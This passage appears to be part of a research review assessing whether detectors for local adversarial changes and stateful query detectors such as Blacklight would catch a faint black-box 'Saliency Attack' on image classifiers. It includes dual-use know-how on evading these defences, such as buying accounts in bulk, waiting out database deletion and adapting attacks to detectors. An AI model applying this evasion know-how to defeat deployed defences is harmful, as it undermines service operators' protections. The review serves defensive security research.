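Several detectors built for small or local changes have caught more than 90% of the attacks they were designed to detect. Those attacks changed a few pixels strongly or added a visible patch. The tests included no faint changes to an image's main object, so the best way to predict how the detectors would handle the Saliency Attack is to check whether their assumptions fit it.

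### Strongly altered pixels

Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, observe that an attacker who keeps L0 low by altering only a few pixels usually has to alter each of them a lot, and that these pixels tend to be scattered across the picture. In their test of Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack (CW-L0) on 100 CIFAR-10 images, about 90% of the altered pixels ended up with extreme values. Their detector, AEPecker, repairs such pixels and compares the image with the repaired copy.

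The repair works as follows:

1. In each colour channel, AEPecker marks values below a low threshold or above a high one. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.7 worked best for undoing CW-L0. It skips light areas such as sky, where all three channels are high.
2. It removes the mark from any connected region above a set size. The recommended size is between three and ten pixels.
3. It fills in the remaining marked values from their surroundings, a technique called inpainting.

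Suppose an attack changes a pixel's red, green and blue values from 0.32, 0.56 and 0.62 to 0.33, 0.55 and 0.96. Only the blue value is extreme, so AEPecker replaces it with an estimate from the neighbouring pixels. This estimate will probably be much closer to 0.62.

A Siamese network then makes the comparison. It consists of two copies of one small network with identical weights. One copy processes the submitted image and the other the repaired image, and the detector measures the distance D between their outputs. Training minimises

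loss = (1 − Y) · ½D² + Y · ½[max(0, m − D)]²

where Y is 0 for a clean image and 1 for an adversarial one, and m is the distance that training tries to put between an adversarial image and its repaired copy. With m set to 1, a distance of 0.2 costs 0.02 if the image is clean but 0.32 if it is adversarial. A distance of 1 costs 0.5 for a clean image and nothing for an adversarial one.

Zuo and colleagues trained each detector on 10,000 clean and 10,000 adversarial images, then tested it on 1,000 of each. On CIFAR-10, the detector for CW-L0 caught 97.1% of attacks and flagged 5.5% of clean images. The detector for JSMA, which also changes few pixels, caught 99.7% and flagged no clean images. The table shows the results when they trained one detector on both attacks, and when they rounded the colours instead of inpainting.

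| Detector on CIFAR-10 | CW-L0 detected | JSMA detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese network with inpainting | 98.4% | 99.5% | 2.0% |
| Siamese network with rounding | 99.4% | 99.6% | 2.1% |
| Feature squeezing | 98.1% | 83.7% | 4.9% |

#### AEPecker's adaptive test

Zuo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the repair. They changed CW-L0 so that it inpainted each intermediate image and checked whether the result still fooled the classifier. If not, the attack tried again, up to ten times. Only 7 of 100 attempts evaded detection, whereas He and colleagues had used a similar method to get past feature squeezing every time.

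This is a fairly mild test of the detector. The attacker checks the effect of inpainting but doesn't use the Siamese network's output to guide the search. Zuo and colleagues left attacks that include the detector in their objective for later work. The attacker also tries to alter as few pixels as possible. Without that aim, it could make smaller changes to more pixels, which is roughly what the Saliency Attack does.

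#### Would the repair find a faint block?

The Saliency Attack changes each value by at most 0.05, so a value of 0.50 stays between 0.45 and 0.55, which is not extreme. If the original values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about one altered value in twenty would newly cross a threshold. In smooth parts of the picture, the values that did would often form spots of more than ten pixels, and AEPecker ignores spots that large. The inpainting would therefore leave most of the change in place, and would also alter any small dark or bright details in the original photograph.

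However, the mask may matter less than this suggests. Zuo and colleagues' Siamese network did as well with rounding as with inpainting, although rounding does little to remove strongly altered pixels. The network evidently learned to recognise altered images even when the repair was poor. If retrained on the Saliency Attack, it might learn to recognise the edges of faint blocks, as a steganalysis network might.

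AEPecker also has an advantage over feature squeezing, because it does not use the target classifier. Stopping when two labels are nearly tied may have helped the Saliency Attack evade feature squeezing, but it would not change the Siamese network's score. Zuo and colleagues list full-size ImageNet photographs and attacks limited by L-infinity as future work, and the Saliency Attack's main test involves both.

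### Visible patches

A patch replaces part of the picture, whereas a faint attack adds a small change to what is already there. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write a patched image as

x′ = (1 − p) · x + p · δ

where the mask p is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and δ is the patch's own pattern. Nothing of the original picture x remains where p is 1. Sharma and colleagues explain that patches give up stealth because a change confined to a small area has to be strong to succeed. Patch detectors can take advantage of both the strength and the confined area.

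#### SentiNet

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) describes a detector for patches that work on many different images. The detector uses methods for explaining a classifier's decisions to find the image region responsible for the label, then tests that region's effect on other, clean images. A patch that makes the classifier label a banana "toaster" should also make it label a picture of a dog "toaster". SentiNet needs no training and no examples of the attack. Chou and colleagues report that it withstands patches designed to defeat its components.

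The weakness of this approach is that some local attacks work on only one image or one person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, reproduced SentiNet and compared it with their own detector, TaintRadar. The table gives detection rates for the middle patch size they tested, with patches in the bottom-right corner of ImageNet photographs. They made each patch at several sizes so it would work at different distances.

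| Images used to make each patch | SentiNet | TaintRadar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.4% | 95.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| 16 | 99.4% | 97.3% |

SentiNet is good at detecting patches that the attacker made from several images so that they also work on new ones. Its detection rate is about 40 percentage points lower for patches made from a single image.

#### How TaintRadar works

TaintRadar doesn't need the patch to work on other images. It covers the suspicious region in the submitted image itself and measures how many places the label falls in the classifier's ranking:

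1. It classifies the image and uses gradients in the last convolutional layer to find the critical region, which is the area that most supports the predicted label.
2. It covers this region, with random noise for scenes or an average face for portraits, and classifies the image again. It then selects the K labels whose scores have risen most.
3. For each of these labels, it maps the area that had been holding the score down, and keeps only the part that all K areas share.
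4. It covers the shared area in the original image and classifies it once more. If the original label has fallen by more than a set number of places, TaintRadar flags the image.

The shared area is there to prevent false alarms. Covering the whole critical region often changes the label of a clean photograph too, since the region may contain most of the main object. But in a clean picture of a cat, for example, the ear may suppress some labels and the tail others, so the areas for different labels overlap little. A patch has to suppress many labels from one small place, so the areas for those labels largely overlap.

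Li and colleagues chose both settings using only clean images, aiming for a false-positive rate of 6%. For scenes, they set K to 9 and required the label to fall by more than two places.

#### TaintRadar's results

Li and colleagues report that TaintRadar had a detection rate of over 93% for scenes, with false positives at about 6%. For randomly placed patches made from one image at several sizes, the detection rate for the largest size was only 82.1%. They attribute the lower rates for randomly placed patches to those that covered the main object. In a physical test with a printed patch beside a banana, TaintRadar caught 88.6% of the video frames that fooled the classifier and flagged 0.17% of the clean ones.

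Attacks on face recognition were harder to detect. Li and colleagues digitally added spectacle frames that made a face-recognition model mistake the wearer for a particular celebrity. TaintRadar caught 73.4% of 978 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 5.5% of clean portraits. SentiNet caught only seven attacks (0.7%), because the frames fooled the model on almost none of SentiNet's test faces.

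The adaptive tests were more demanding than AEPecker's:

- Li and colleagues designed patches that also misled the search for the critical region. These attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time with TaintRadar in place.
- They chose a wrong label that already ranked high on the clean images, so that it would have less far to fall. TaintRadar caught 91.8% of these attacks when the patch had to work on many kinds of image, but 68.4% when it was aimed at one kind.
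- They attacked the whole detection process at once, using a smooth approximation for the step that has no usable gradient. This succeeded on 25% of 200 images, with 7% of each image altered.

#### The same assumptions on a dog's face

SentiNet assumes that an adversarial change will still mislead the classifier when moved to another image. This is unlikely to hold for the Saliency Attack, which tailors each change to one photograph. The adversarial glasses are similar in this respect, and SentiNet missed almost all of them.

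TaintRadar relies on the attack being a visible object that doesn't cover the real one. If the Saliency Attack makes the classifier label a beagle "basset" by altering the dog's face, the region that supports "basset" is probably also the face. Covering it hides both the attack and the evidence for "beagle", so the result may look much like that for a clean photograph. The areas that suppress other labels may also be as scattered as in a clean photograph, because the dog's ears and muzzle are still visible and count against labels such as "toaster".

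The ranking threshold could be another obstacle. A patch that makes a classifier label a banana as a toaster promotes a label that may have ranked hundreds of places down, and covering the patch sends that label back down. The Saliency Attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it may promote one that already ranked near the top. If "basset" was second before the attack, undoing the change completely would lower it by only one place, too little for the detector to flag.

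These mismatches are reasons for doubt, not measured failures, and some of Li and colleagues' results point the other way. TaintRadar caught nearly three-quarters of the glasses attacks, even though the glasses cover features that matter to a face-recognition model. It also caught more than two-thirds of the patches that promoted a label with less far to fall. But both attacks could change pixels by any amount within their region, which probably gave TaintRadar a more concentrated target than a change of 0.05 would.

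Li and colleagues acknowledge that TaintRadar can't locate scattered pixels, because it finds regions in the last convolutional layer, which is much coarser than the image. Their example is stickers on a road sign that shrink to a few separate pixels when the classifier resizes the picture to 32 by 32. The Saliency Attack's larger blocks might still show up in that layer, but its finest details probably would not.

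### Cleaning methods for local changes

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) removes noise by smoothing areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply before the image reaches the classifier. It does not decide whether an image is adversarial, so it has no detection rate. The method targets adversarial patches and LaVAN, a smaller kind of visible patch, and assumes that the attack adds concentrated fine detail away from the main object.

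Neither part of that assumption holds for the Saliency Attack. A raised block adds a step of only 0.05 at its border, or 0.10 where it meets a lowered block. Fur or feathers can easily vary by more than that between neighbouring pixels. A setting sensitive enough to smooth the block's edges would therefore also smooth away parts of the animal that the classifier needs.

Sources differ on how well local gradient smoothing withstands an adaptive attacker. *Local Gradients Smoothing* reports that, of the defences it compared, the method was by far the most resistant to BPDA, a technique that lets an attacker calculate gradients by approximating the steps of a defence that would otherwise prevent this. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats this result. Li and colleagues, citing later work, say that the method is not robust to BPDA. Both claims can be true if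 the other defences in the original comparison were even less robust.

A cleaning method can also have the least effect on the part of the image that was attacked. *SAD* (Tran, Patrick and colleagues, 2020) uses a salient-object model to set how strongly each part of an image is compressed. In one example, it compresses the background to a JPEG quality of 20% and the main object to 90%. This preserves the most important detail and can remove much of an attack that covers the whole image, but it would leave the Saliency Attack's changes in the least compressed part.

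One measurement by Tran and colleagues does support the idea that a defender can recover roughly the region that the attacker used. They compared a salient-object model's maps with maps based on human labels for 1,000 photographs. The correlation was 0.912 for the clean images, 0.909 after DeepFool and 0.843 after FGSM.

### Comparing what the classifier attends to

Other detectors use a different kind of saliency map, Grad-CAM, which marks the areas of an image that supported the classifier's chosen label. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, expect this map to centre on the main object in a clean image and elsewhere in an adversarial one.

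Ye and colleagues' detector lays the map over the submitted image and classifies the result. The label should stay the same if the map highlights the right object, so the detector flags the image if the label changes. They also disturb the image by either reversing the order of the colour channels or subtracting the average brightness.

The table shows their results on ImageNet photographs with the VGG16 classifier. Where a map is used, its strength is 10%. The share of clean images flagged is calculated from the share whose label stayed correct.

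| Change before the second classification | Clean images flagged | FGSM detected | CW (L2) detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map alone | 5.2% | 18.4% | 30.4% |
| Reversed colours alone | 5.2% | 70.7% | 53.6% |
| Reversed colours and map | 5.7% | 69.5% | 47.8% |
| Brightness change alone | 6.3% | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| Brightness change and map | 6.3% | 82.8% | 69.6% |

The map improves detection surprisingly little. Adding it to the reversed colours lowers both detection rates, and adding it to the brightness change helps only against the CW attack. Most of the detection comes from checking whether the label stays the same when the colour or brightness changes, which is close to feature squeezing. Against the CW attack, even the best combination in the table falls short of the detection rate of over 80% that Ye and colleagues claim in their introduction. A stronger map catches more attacks but also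 flags more clean images. At a strength of 50%, the map alone caught 76.8% of CW images on VGG16 but flagged 30.5% of clean ones.

This detector might still do better against the Saliency Attack than its theory suggests. It raises an alarm whenever the label changes, and the Saliency Attack often stops when two labels are nearly tied, so even a slight disturbance could change the label. Ye and colleagues tested only white-box attacks and left black-box attacks for future work.

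#### Does a local attack move the map?

*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) compared the maps of clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images for two attacks. The black-box pixel attack either drew the network's attention to the altered pixels or pushed it away from them. PGD, which changes the whole image slightly, kept attention on the same region but made that region count as evidence for the wrong class.

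A detector that looks for attention in an unusual place should therefore do better against the pixel attack than against PGD. The Saliency Attack is a local black-box attack like the pixel attack, but its changes are faint like PGD's. Those changes are usually on the main object, so a map that moved towards them might still look normal. Kotyan and Vargas base their findings on a few example images and report no detection rates, so their study is only a guide to what a detector might look for.

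#### An attack that starts from the map

An attacker can also use Grad-CAM to choose where to make changes. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Image Patches Based on Network Explanations*, call the areas that most support the correct label "contributing feature regions". Their attack calculates a Grad-CAM map for the correct label, discards pixels below a threshold and weights the rest by their contribution. It then uses gradients to find a small change, confined to the region, that causes a misclassification.

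The method is white-box, though attackers could also use it in a transfer attack. On ImageNet, it fooled the target every time, and the altered images had a structural similarity of 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The changes were faint but not very local, covering about 65% of the values (98,431 of 150,528), compared with 3.4% for the Saliency Attack on Inception v3. Qian and colleagues found that raising the threshold could shrink the region without reducing the success rate.

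The attack succeeded 79.9% and 77.6% of the time against two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. These figures are not detection rates, but the attack is closer to the Saliency Attack than anything in the tests of AEPecker, SentiNet, TaintRadar or Ye and colleagues' detector, because its changes are both faint and aimed at the part of the image responsible for the label.

Another experiment by Qian and colleagues adds to the doubts about TaintRadar. When they blacked out the contributing region in clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifiers' accuracy fell by at least 60%, compared with no more than 3% when they blacked out everything else. A large drop after covering that region is therefore normal for a clean image, so a detector has to rely on finer differences, such as TaintRadar's shared area, to recognise an attack on such images.

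### Patch detectors since 2025

*SpaNN* (2025) points out that most earlier patch detectors expect one patch per object, or even one per image, and fail when an attacker uses more. Its own detector uses a range of saliency thresholds, and the paper reports accuracy of at least 96.64% for image classification and 86.13% for object detection, regardless of the number of patches. The Saliency Attack can also change several separate areas, so a detector that handles many regions is a better starting point than one that expects a single patch. But a faint change may not stand out at any of the thresholds.

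*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) takes a simpler approach, training a conventional classifier to recognise patched images from features extracted by a standard image network. In one set of tests on patches the classifier had seen in training, accuracy ranged from 97% to 100% with VGG16 and from 86% to 99% with ViT, a network built on attention. The paper also tests unseen patches and patches combined with natural noise. Those tests matter for extending such a detector to faint changes, because the classifier may have learned the appearance of particular patches, or of strong patterns in general.

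*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) notes that denoising and rescaling, which researchers have used against ordinary, faint perturbations, work less well on patches because an attacker can change a patch's pixels without limit. Researchers have therefore developed separate defences for patches. Some find and segment the patch, some use prior knowledge of what patches look like, and others use generative models. Certified defences offer mathematical guarantees, but only for patches up to a size and number fixed in advance.

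Such guarantees don't depend on how visible a patch is, so in principle they could also cover a faint change. The difficulty is the size of the patch they would have to allow for. The Saliency Attack changes few values in total, but it can place its blocks anywhere on the main object, so a single patch containing them all might cover most of that object.

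## Do defences that watch the sequence of queries catch the attack?

A stateful detector compares each query with earlier ones. In their inventors' tests, these detectors caught every ordinary query attack, usually long before it could succeed. We know of no test of these detectors on the Saliency Attack. It should be easy to catch because it sends almost 2,000 near-copies of the same photograph, but we infer this from its design and from results on a closely related attack.

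The attack's faint changes make its sequence of queries conspicuous, because every image it sends is almost identical to the original and so closely resembles the others. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022; a different group from the one behind TaintRadar) measured this similarity for eight other attacks on ImageNet photographs. The average L2 distance between consecutive queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than between two randomly chosen photographs.

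### The trail of a Saliency Attack

A 256 by 256 image contains 256 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. If the salient region covers about 35% of the image, roughly 90 of these blocks lie inside it. Testing both directions of change in each takes about 180 queries. Each query differs from the original in a single block, or 0.4% of the pixels, and any two queries differ in at most 0.8%.

The attack ranks all these blocks before it keeps its first change. A detector that responds within 50 queries could therefore stop it before it made any progress, unless altering one of the first blocks alone changed the label. The full search averages 1,947 queries on Inception v3 and 676 on ResNet50. Later queries contain several altered blocks, but each trial changes only one block or part of one, so it still closely resembles the queries just before it.

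### Counting near-copies in one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, describe what they believe was the first detector to use past queries against adversarial examples. It keeps each user's recent queries and calculates how close a new query x is to the most similar ones:

d(x) = (1/k) · Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖ [over the k nearest past queries xᵢ]

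E is an encoder, a small neural network that turns an image into 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it to produce similar numbers for an image and a slightly shifted, rotated or brightened copy. They set k to 50. If d(x) falls below a threshold, the service closes the account and can delete its history. They chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if these arrived in random order.

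In tests of this detector, the NES attack, which estimates the gradient from many slightly different copies of an image, took an average of 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both attacks set off about one alarm every 51 queries, which is as often as the detector can raise one, since it needs 50 past queries for comparison.

Both attacks still succeeded on every image, because the attacker in the test could open a new account after each alarm. Chen and colleagues measure the defence by the number of accounts an attack uses up, and assume that each account requires something like a fee or a valid phone number.

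Li and colleagues later tested this detector against Moon and colleagues' Parsimonious Attack, which they call ECO and whose block search resembles the Saliency Attack's. On CIFAR-10, the detector raised an alarm about every 53 queries. At that rate, an average Saliency Attack would use up about 37 accounts on Inception v3 and 13 on ResNet50. That might deter an attacker who needs a credit card for each account, but it is unlikely to deter one who can buy accounts in bulk.

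The estimate assumes that the detector would work as well on ImageNet photographs, for which Chen and colleagues did not train an encoder. They also designed it for services that return only a label. They warn that it doesn't carry over to services that return scores, because scores give a skilled attacker more ways to hide the purpose of the queries, and they confirmed that an adapted version of NES could succeed against it. The Saliency Attack requires scores, so it targets the services that are harder to protect. But the Parsimonious Attack also uses scores, and it was regularly detected when Li and colleagues ran it unmodified, so the warning applies mainly to attackers who adapt their methods to the defence.

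### Matching fingerprints across all accounts

Blacklight, the detector of Li and colleagues, compares each query with everyone's earlier queries, so opening a new account doesn't help the attacker. Comparing whole images would be far too slow. Li and colleagues found that checking one ImageNet photograph against a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight instead reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

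1. It adds a secret random number (a "salt") to each value on the scale from 0 to 255, wrapping round at the top, then divides by 50 and rounds down.
2. It lays the rounded values out in one long row and takes every run of 50 consecutive values as a segment. Smaller colour images use runs of 20.
3. It converts each segment to a number with a secure one-way hash, a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.
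4. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint, and flags the image if more than 25 of them match those of any one earlier query.

The rounding removes many small changes. For example, a value of 120 plus a salt of 60 is 180, which rounds down to level 3. If an attack raises the value by 13, the sum is 193, which is still level 3. The Saliency Attack changes values by at most 13, and a change of that size reaches a new level only about one time in four. Choosing the largest hashes gives the same result each time for the same image, but an attacker who doesn't know the salts can't predict which segments will count.

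We can estimate how this would affect the Saliency Attack's first queries. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,559 overlapping segments. If the three colour values of each pixel lie side by side, a block of 16 by 16 pixels touches 97 segments in each of its 16 rows, or 1,552 in all. That is 0.8% of the total, so even without rounding, the query and the original should share 49 or 50 of their 50 hashes, and 26 are enough to raise an alarm. A final image with nine altered blocks would still share about 46.

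#### Results on block searches and other attacks

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on eight query attacks, each designed to produce a particular wrong label. The table gives the results for five of them on ImageNet. Each attack could change the image by at most 0.05, measured in L-infinity or in a version of L2 averaged over the image's values.

| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Mean queries without Blacklight | Mean queries to first alarm | Queries flagged |
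|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 93% | 11,304 | 2 | 99.6% |
| NES, using scores | 99% | 11,201 | 2 | 99.4% |
| HSJA | 99% | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% |
| SurFree | 100% | 8,783 | 7 | 97.6% |
| Boundary | 74% | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% |

Blacklight detected every run of every attack. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The share of queries flagged matters more here than the speed of the first alarm, because a persistent attacker can learn from every answered query.

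The Parsimonious Attack is the best guide to how these defences would perform against the Saliency Attack. Each of its trials reverses the change in a block, which moves the pixel values by 0.10, whereas the Saliency Attack's first trials move them by only 0.05. Boundary Attack takes longer to detect because it approaches the original image slowly. The Saliency Attack starts from the original image, so its second query should already match its first.

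The attack's shorter search is unlikely to prevent detection. The first version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports a test that kept only an evenly spaced sample of each attack's queries, to imitate a much more efficient attack. With 10 queries left per attack, the detector caught every Parsimonious Attack, but only 48% of Boundary attacks and 31% of label-only NES attacks.

Li and colleagues also tested one localised attack, a version of Sparse-RS. It searches for a visible patch that works on many images. Blacklight detected every run and flagged more than 97.6% of the queries. The researchers call for more work on such attacks before drawing firm conclusions.

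### Innocent near-copies

Ordinary users also send similar pictures, for example when they photograph the same scene several times, crop a picture and try again, or submit frames from a video. A detector that relies on similarity alone may wrongly flag these queries as an attack.

Blacklight lets most harmless similar images through because it only looks for images whose pixel values are almost identical. When Li and colleagues sent it a million ImageNet photographs, it flagged 0.37%. They also downloaded 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search terms, such as "snail" and "teapot". The average false-positive rate was again 0.37%, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". On more than half a million frames from YouTube videos of celebrities, the rate was 1.74%. A standard perceptual hash, which programs use to find altered copies of a picture, did much worse, flagging over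 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames.

Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates before the Flickr and video tests, so the rates leave out people who send the same file twice. A service could return its earlier answer when it receives a duplicate, which would give an attacker no new information.

Video from a fixed camera is a harder case. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, gave Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 camera stills at ImageNet size, and it flagged 96 of them. A low error rate per frame can still produce a high rate per sequence. If Blacklight flags 1.74% of frames and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one frame in 58% of sequences of 50. The camera's unchanging background could easily explain the gap between 58% and 96%.

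How much these false alarms matter depends on what the defence does after it flags a query. Blacklight refuses the query but leaves the account open, so an honest user loses only one answer. Under Chen and colleagues' scheme, the user can lose the account. But even refused queries would be a serious problem for a security company that sends a steady stream of stills.

### Checking how the scores change over time

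Lee and colleagues try to distinguish attack queries from harmless near-copies by using the classifier's scores as well as the images. They reason that stills from a camera look alike, but their scores vary over time without a pattern. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so each score should depend on earlier ones.

The first phase of their detector works much like Blacklight. It groups similar queries into sequences, with a looser standard of similarity that catches more attacks but also more innocent images. When a sequence reaches 15 queries, the second phase takes the label of its first image and lists the score for that label on every query. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones:

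Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρⱼ² / (n − j) [over lags j from 1 to h]

In this formula, n is the number of queries, ρⱼ is the correlation between scores that are j queries apart, and h is the largest gap tested. Suppose there are 15 queries and the test uses only neighbouring scores. With a correlation of 0.6, Q is 6.6, and a value at least that high would come up by chance about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, Q is 0.7, and the chance is about 39%. The detector raises an alarm if this probability is below 2.5%.

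The table shows how many of 100 sequences each detector flagged at ImageNet size. The attack sequences came from five attacks, including Square Attack and SimBA. Lee and colleagues chose the settings for the tuned version of Blacklight to maximise its overall accuracy.

| Detector | Attacks | Unrelated photographs | One photograph with random noise | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
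| Blacklight, tuned | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, their detector again flagged every attack and none of the benign sequences. Tuning Blacklight to remove its false alarms also made it miss more than half of the attacks, which shows how hard it is to detect attacks from query similarity alone.

The defence flagged no innocent sequences in the evaluation, but it probably will in use. With a threshold of 2.5%, the Ljung–Box test should flag about one in forty sequences even if the scores are unrelated. Real video can also produce related scores. For example, if a car slowly crosses the picture, the score for "car" may rise and fall smoothly between frames.

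In a second test, Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. Their detector caught 100% of attack queries on average on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false-positive rates of 0% and 6% respectively. For Blacklight at its standard settings, they report detection rates of 97% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, with false-positive rates of 31% and 42%.

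It is unclear what these false-positive rates mean, because Lee and colleagues define them in one place as the share of benign queries that are flagged and in another as the share of flagged queries that are benign. Under the first definition, the 42% is hard to reconcile with the results of Li and colleagues, because Blacklight would flag only 29% of the benign images if it flagged every still and 0.37% of the ordinary photographs. The test on separate sequences is easier to interpret.

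#### Would the scores expose the Saliency Attack?

On average, the detector identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. After 45 queries, the Saliency Attack would be only a quarter of the way through its first ranking of blocks.

At that stage, however, the Saliency Attack doesn't fit the theory behind the second phase. It tests every block on the untouched image, so these queries don't depend on earlier answers. Its scores won't necessarily drift downwards until it starts keeping changes, after about 180 queries.

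They may be correlated anyway. If the attack raises and then lowers each block in turn, one change will often increase the score for the true class and the other decrease it, so the scores would zigzag. The Ljung–Box test detects zigzags as well as trends because it squares the correlations. Neighbouring blocks may also have similar effects. The detector might need more than 45 queries, but it would probably catch the attack once the score began to fall, on average with well over a thousand queries still to go.

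Lee and colleagues also discuss an older method, Boundary Detection, which flags accounts that send many images with two nearly tied labels. They argue that this may catch the attacker too late, because an attacker who has reached a near-tie is close to success. This objection applies strongly to the Saliency Attack, which reaches a near-tie only at the end of its search.

### What the service has to keep

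A Blacklight fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes, and a database of a million needs about 2 gigabytes. According to Li and colleagues, Facebook's moderation system receives 300 million images a day. At that rate, a day's fingerprints would fill about 600 gigabytes. The search time hardly grows with the size of the database. With a million stored queries, checking a CIFAR-10 image took 4 to 8 milliseconds, while the classifier itself took 50. The detector of Chen and colleagues would take 12 seconds to check an image against a million stored queries, which is one reason it keeps each user's history separate.

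Any real service eventually has to delete old query records, and a patient attacker could wait for this. Li and colleagues estimated how long an attack on CIFAR-10 would take if Blacklight cleared its database every day. The fastest attack, HSJA, would need about three years, and the Parsimonious Attack about 14.

Chen and colleagues point out that keeping users' pictures is also a privacy risk. Their detector reduces this risk by storing the encoder's 256 numbers instead of the image, though these may still reveal something about what the picture shows. Blacklight's hashes should reveal less, but they still let the service tell that two accounts sent almost the same photograph, which some users may not want it to know.

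### Attackers who adapt to the detector

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023), which Lee and colleagues cite, showed that attackers can modify existing query attacks to evade detectors that rely on similarity.

Lee and colleagues applied this approach to two label-only attacks, with 20 images from each dataset. On ImageNet, the adapted HSJA succeeded against Blacklight on 35% of images and the adapted Boundary Attack on 55%. Neither succeeded on CIFAR-10. Evasion made HSJA less reliable, but its successful attacks took an average of 23,075 queries, about the same as the 20,000 to 24,000 it needs with no defence.

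Blacklight did much better when its inventors, Li and colleagues, tested it. The strongest of several adaptive attacks they designed failed every time, even when the attacker knew all of Blacklight's settings except the secret salts. Lee and colleagues also describe a simpler evasion that works against Blacklight's recommended settings, but they show only an example and give no success rate.

They respond by adding more randomness to the rounding, so that an attacker can't easily learn how different two queries need to be. The score test also lets them treat less similar images as suspicious without flagging every camera. Neither adapted attack succeeded against the first phase of their detector within 50,000 queries, but with only 20 images per dataset, the true success rate on either dataset could be as high as 14%. Both attacks use only labels, so these results don't address Chen and colleagues'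 warning about attackers who can see scores.

A block search may be particularly hard to disguise, because it depends on small differences between scores. In the 2020 version of their paper, Li and colleagues added random noise to each query of several attacks on CIFAR-10. When the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.0005, about an eighth of the smallest difference between pixel values in an ordinary image file, the Parsimonious Attack's success rate fell to zero, while Boundary Attack still succeeded 90% of the time. The Saliency Attack also compares blocks by small changes in the margin, so it may be just as sensitive to noise, though a search designed to cope with noise might not be.

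Stateful detectors can't catch a transfer attack that sends the target only the finished image. Chen et al. and Li et al. both suggest combining stateful detection with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made for several other models.

Chen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with examples generated with FGSM for another model. The training reduced the classifier's error rate on these examples from 73.8% to 14.4%, but nearly doubled its error rate on clean images, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

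## What do the reported detection rates say about a defence in use?

Most published detection rates come from tests in which the attacker knew nothing about the detector. They measure how often the detector caught one fixed set of images, which is useful for comparing attacks. A service that installs a detector needs to know how well it works against people trying to evade it, and the evidence on that is much less encouraging.

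Suppose a detector catches 90% of the images from one attack, 70% from a second and 20% from a third. An attacker who can choose will use the third, so the average of 60% is a poor measure of security. Attackers can also try again. If a detector catches 90% of an attacker's images and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one image through. Real attempts are rarely independent, and a service may close the account after the first alarm, but a per-image detection rate reflects neither.

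### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know the detector exists. The second knows how the defender trained it but doesn't have the trained detector. The third knows everything, including the detector's parameters. The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the attacker always aimed for a particular wrong label.

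Six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested did much worse than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used their own, stronger CW attack. For example, one detector, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images from the simpler attacks FGSM and JSMA. Against CW, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

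An attacker who knew the detector could defeat any of the ten detectors. Five gave no protection, and most of the others only slightly increased the size of the change the attacker needed. The table shows some of the results, with distortion measured in L2.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers trained on attacks | About 98% caught on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% caught with 40% false positives | Always succeeds, with about 10% more distortion on MNIST |
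| Network reading inner layers | 81% caught on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Succeeds with 34% more distortion |
| Kernel density | Works on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST with 86% more distortion |
| Uncertainty when random parts of the network are off | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time, with about five times the distortion on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | Undoes 80% of attacks on MNIST | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

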